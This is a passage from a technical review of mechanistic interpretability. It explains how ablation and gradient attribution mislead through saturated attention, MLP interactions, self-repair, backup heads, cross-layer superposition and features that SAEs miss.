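| Neither | 0 | 0.50 |

Removing either contribution lowers the attention by 0.10, but removing both lowers it by 0.48. Ablating them one at a time would account for only 0.20 of that drop. The softmax is saturated, with the first token getting nearly all the attention, so either contribution is almost enough by itself.

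Gradient estimates are even less accurate here. The slope of the softmax at a score of 4 is about 0.018, so the gradient estimate for a contribution of 2 is 0.035, about a third of the true effect of removing it. Bushnaq and colleagues use gradients to draw the edges of their attribution graphs and warn that these edges tend to understate effects that pass through saturated attention.

One remedy is to explain the attention score instead of the attention itself, because the individual contributions sum to the score. Kamath and colleagues' QK attribution does this, but it doesn't explain how tokens compete for attention. Another remedy is to test parts in combination, but even 20 parts have more than a million combinations.

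MLP layers can produce the opposite error. Suppose a neuron's input is the sum of two pieces that each contribute 1, plus a bias of −1.5. After a ReLU, the neuron's value is 0.5. Removing either piece or both lowers it to 0, so the separate effects add up to 1.0, twice the joint effect. Neither piece has a fixed share of the result, because the neuron is active only when both are present.

If every piece of an MLP's weights interacted with every other piece in this way, a list of the pieces would explain little. But Bushnaq and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that training should discourage strong interactions between unrelated computations in the same layer, such as recalling which city the Eiffel Tower is in and adding months, because a model makes fewer mistakes when they don't disturb each other.

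They also made a rough measurement for the pieces of the matrix that feeds the neurons. The interaction of piece $c'$ with piece $c$ is

$$I_{c,c'} = \frac{\sum_i |U_{i,c}|\,|U_{i,c'}|}{\sum_i U_{i,c}^2} \cdot \frac{\sum_t |z_{t,c}|\,|z_{t,c'}|}{\sum_t z_{t,c}^2},$$

where $U_{i,c}$ is the weight from piece $c$ to neuron $i$, and $z_{t,c}$ is the piece's activation on token $t$ multiplied by its causal importance. The first factor measures whether the pieces feed the same neurons, and the second whether the model uses them on the same tokens. For example, two equally strong pieces might each feed two neurons, one of which they share, and be active together on a tenth of the tokens where each is active. Their interaction is then ½ × 0.1 = 0.05. A piece's interaction with itself is always 1.

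In the first MLP layer, most values were much smaller than 1. Many of the large ones were between pieces that the team had already grouped into one component. Others came from a few pieces that interacted with almost everything. The second MLP layer had many more interactions, which the team thinks may mean that VPD decomposed that layer badly.

These results are encouraging but provide little evidence about nonlinearity itself. Two pieces can change the same neuron's input while its response stays nearly linear. Their effects then add almost exactly, but $I_{c,c'}$ can still be large. The measure also doesn't show whether an interaction affects the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure crude and regard the question as open.

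### Self-repair

Ablation can also mislead because later parts of the model change their behaviour to compensate when an earlier part is missing, an effect researchers call self-repair. The backup name-mover heads of the IOI circuit were an early example, and Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout during training had caused them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated, even in language models trained without dropout.

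Some of the compensation comes from heads that normally work against the right answer. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues (2023) studied heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of a token the model is already about to predict. Ablating the name movers makes the model predict the right name less strongly, so these heads suppress it less. Two of them, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the IOI task. The backup heads compensate through a different mechanism.

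Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether this also happens on ordinary text. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, the amount that the head itself adds to that logit:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

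If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this self-repair for many later-layer heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's logit even rose after the ablation.

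Possibly 30% of the repair came from the normalisation step before the unembedding, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream. If $S'$ is the new divisor, the change in the logit, for a head with nothing after it except this step, is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

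Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head adds 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss of the head's contribution, even though no other part of the model now performs the head's function.

Another part of the repair came from a few MLP neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and do so less when the head is missing. Different neurons did this on different prompts. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

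Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensating parts already oppose the ablated part in the intact model. In their view, the ablation removes what these parts were opposing and doesn't switch them on.

To test this, they asked four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. The team set these neurons to a series of values between their activation on a statement and their activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer. Let $\lambda$ be 1 for the original activation, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the opposite statement's activation. If $E_r$ is the contribution of a later neuron or singular direction $r$ to the correct answer, their claim is that

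$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

A direction with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$ contributes 1 − 1 = 0 in the intact model, so it looks irrelevant. At $\lambda = 0$ it contributes 1, so it appears to have switched on, although the direction itself has not changed. If a part really switched on, its contribution would stay flat until the signal had fallen far enough and then rise.

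Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero; 52 of these opposed the main neurons' signal and 16 passed it on. Lines fitted at $\lambda$ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

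This is good evidence that at least some compensation is already present before an ablation. It doesn't show that the response is exactly linear, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range, and the responses level off beyond $\lambda = -1$. The team also chose the 81 directions because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. The result is compatible with the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, since in ordinary text the directions and the amount of signal vary from token to token.

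Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu checked, far less than the earlier 30%. This may be because changing one or two neurons alters the length of the residual stream less than replacing a whole head's output does.

### Looking for backups

Self-repair can hide a part's importance, and one way to reveal it is to ablate the part after removing others. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure how much the effect of ablating a head grows after removing a known set of heads. In the IOI circuit, removing the three name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

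The method ranked the eight known backup heads well above most other heads, with an AUC of 0.941 (0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking). The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage to the model but lowered the score to about 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage. Adding the recovered heads to the circuit also cut a measure of its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

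The ranking is less precise than a reader might expect from the 0.941 figure, because only 8 of the 141 candidates are backups. Its average precision, which depends more on the top of the list, was 0.557. The method also requires already knowing the main heads.

A head whose effect grows when something else is removed may already have been active. In the softmax example, each contribution has an effect of 0.10 while the other is present and 0.38 once the other is gone. Gong and colleagues' score would rise for either one, although both were already active. Similarly, a direction with a constant negative $\gamma_r$ can look dormant in the intact model because its two terms cancel.

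Dividing heads into smaller parts doesn't avoid these problems, since single neurons and singular directions can compensate too. VPD requires that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, but this solves only part of the problem. If piece B fully replaces piece A's effect whenever A is missing, keeping either one preserves the output. VPD could then mark A as important and B as removable, or the reverse, and only a run with nothing removed would show which one the model normally uses.

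### Computation spread across layers

The cancelling and compensating parts are often in different layers, and some features are also spread across layers. Because the residual stream is a sum, a model can build one feature from contributions that make little sense separately. This is called cross-layer superposition when it lets several layers together represent more features than their separate outputs would show.

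Suppose a model represents French text with the direction $f$ and poetry with the direction $g$. A neuron in layer 5 responds to both and writes $f + g$. In layer 6, one neuron responds to French and writes $f - g$, while another responds to poetry and writes $g - f$. The total is $2f$ on French prose and $2g$ on English poetry. Someone who studied only layer 5 would see a neuron that responds to two unrelated features and wrongly writes $g$ as well as $f$ on French prose.

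A cross-layer transcoder can represent the French part of this as one feature that writes $f + g$ in layer 5 and $f - g$ in layer 6. But because its features can write to several layers, it can also skip steps that the model takes, so it only partly solves the problem. The evidence that real models spread features across layers this way, such as Jermyn and colleagues' joint SAE for two layers, is indirect.

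In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Olah reviewed the problems that remained after SAEs had made progress on ordinary superposition. A year earlier, he would have ranked attention superposition as a very minor one. He was optimistic partly because he expected that researchers could work on these problems in parallel.

Researchers have since made uneven progress on several related problems. Cross-layer transcoders are in regular use, but no one has yet confirmed an example of attention superposition in a large model. Interference weights can now be measured, but only in a tiny model, where the features themselves seem to be the limiting factor. So the problems are less independent than Olah hoped.

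### Always-active pieces and missing features

A sparse description is most useful when the list of active parts differs from one token to the next, but some VPD pieces are active almost everywhere. One key piece in the second attention layer is always active, so it helps move every kind of information that the layer's value pieces carry. One of the layer's output pieces is automatically described only as firing on most tokens, and another has no clear pattern.

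Such pieces may do something the model needs on all text, but their presence on a given token explains nothing specific to that token. They probably also interact with most other pieces at the neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues think there are few enough of these pieces to study individually.

Very rare features cause the opposite problem, because SAEs can miss them. Olah described an SAE with 13 million features, including features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods. The Claude model it was trained on also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He estimated at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which suggests that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found, or more than a billion. He called these features a kind of "dark matter" because they may make up most of a model's features but be too rare for current methods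 to find.

This is a rough extrapolation from one city, and a model could store many such facts without a separate feature for each. But if it is roughly right, much of what an SAE fails to reconstruct may be real features. Interference weights would also be harder to study, because a hundred times as many features means ten thousand times as many possible connections.

Some of the missing information may instead belong to features that need more than one dimension. In the same update, Olah discussed features that form a continuous shape, such as one in which midnight on Tuesday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. He suspects that the part of such a shape outside its few main directions can be essential, even though it might look like noise, because it may help the model tell nearby points apart.

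Even the features that an SAE does find can fail to activate on relevant text. Turner, Jermyn and Batson had Claude rate how relevant certain concepts were to 160,000 short texts, then checked whether the matching SAE features were active. Some texts about a concept did not activate its feature. They found some evidence that several features together cover a broad topic, but could not tell whether this explains all the gaps.
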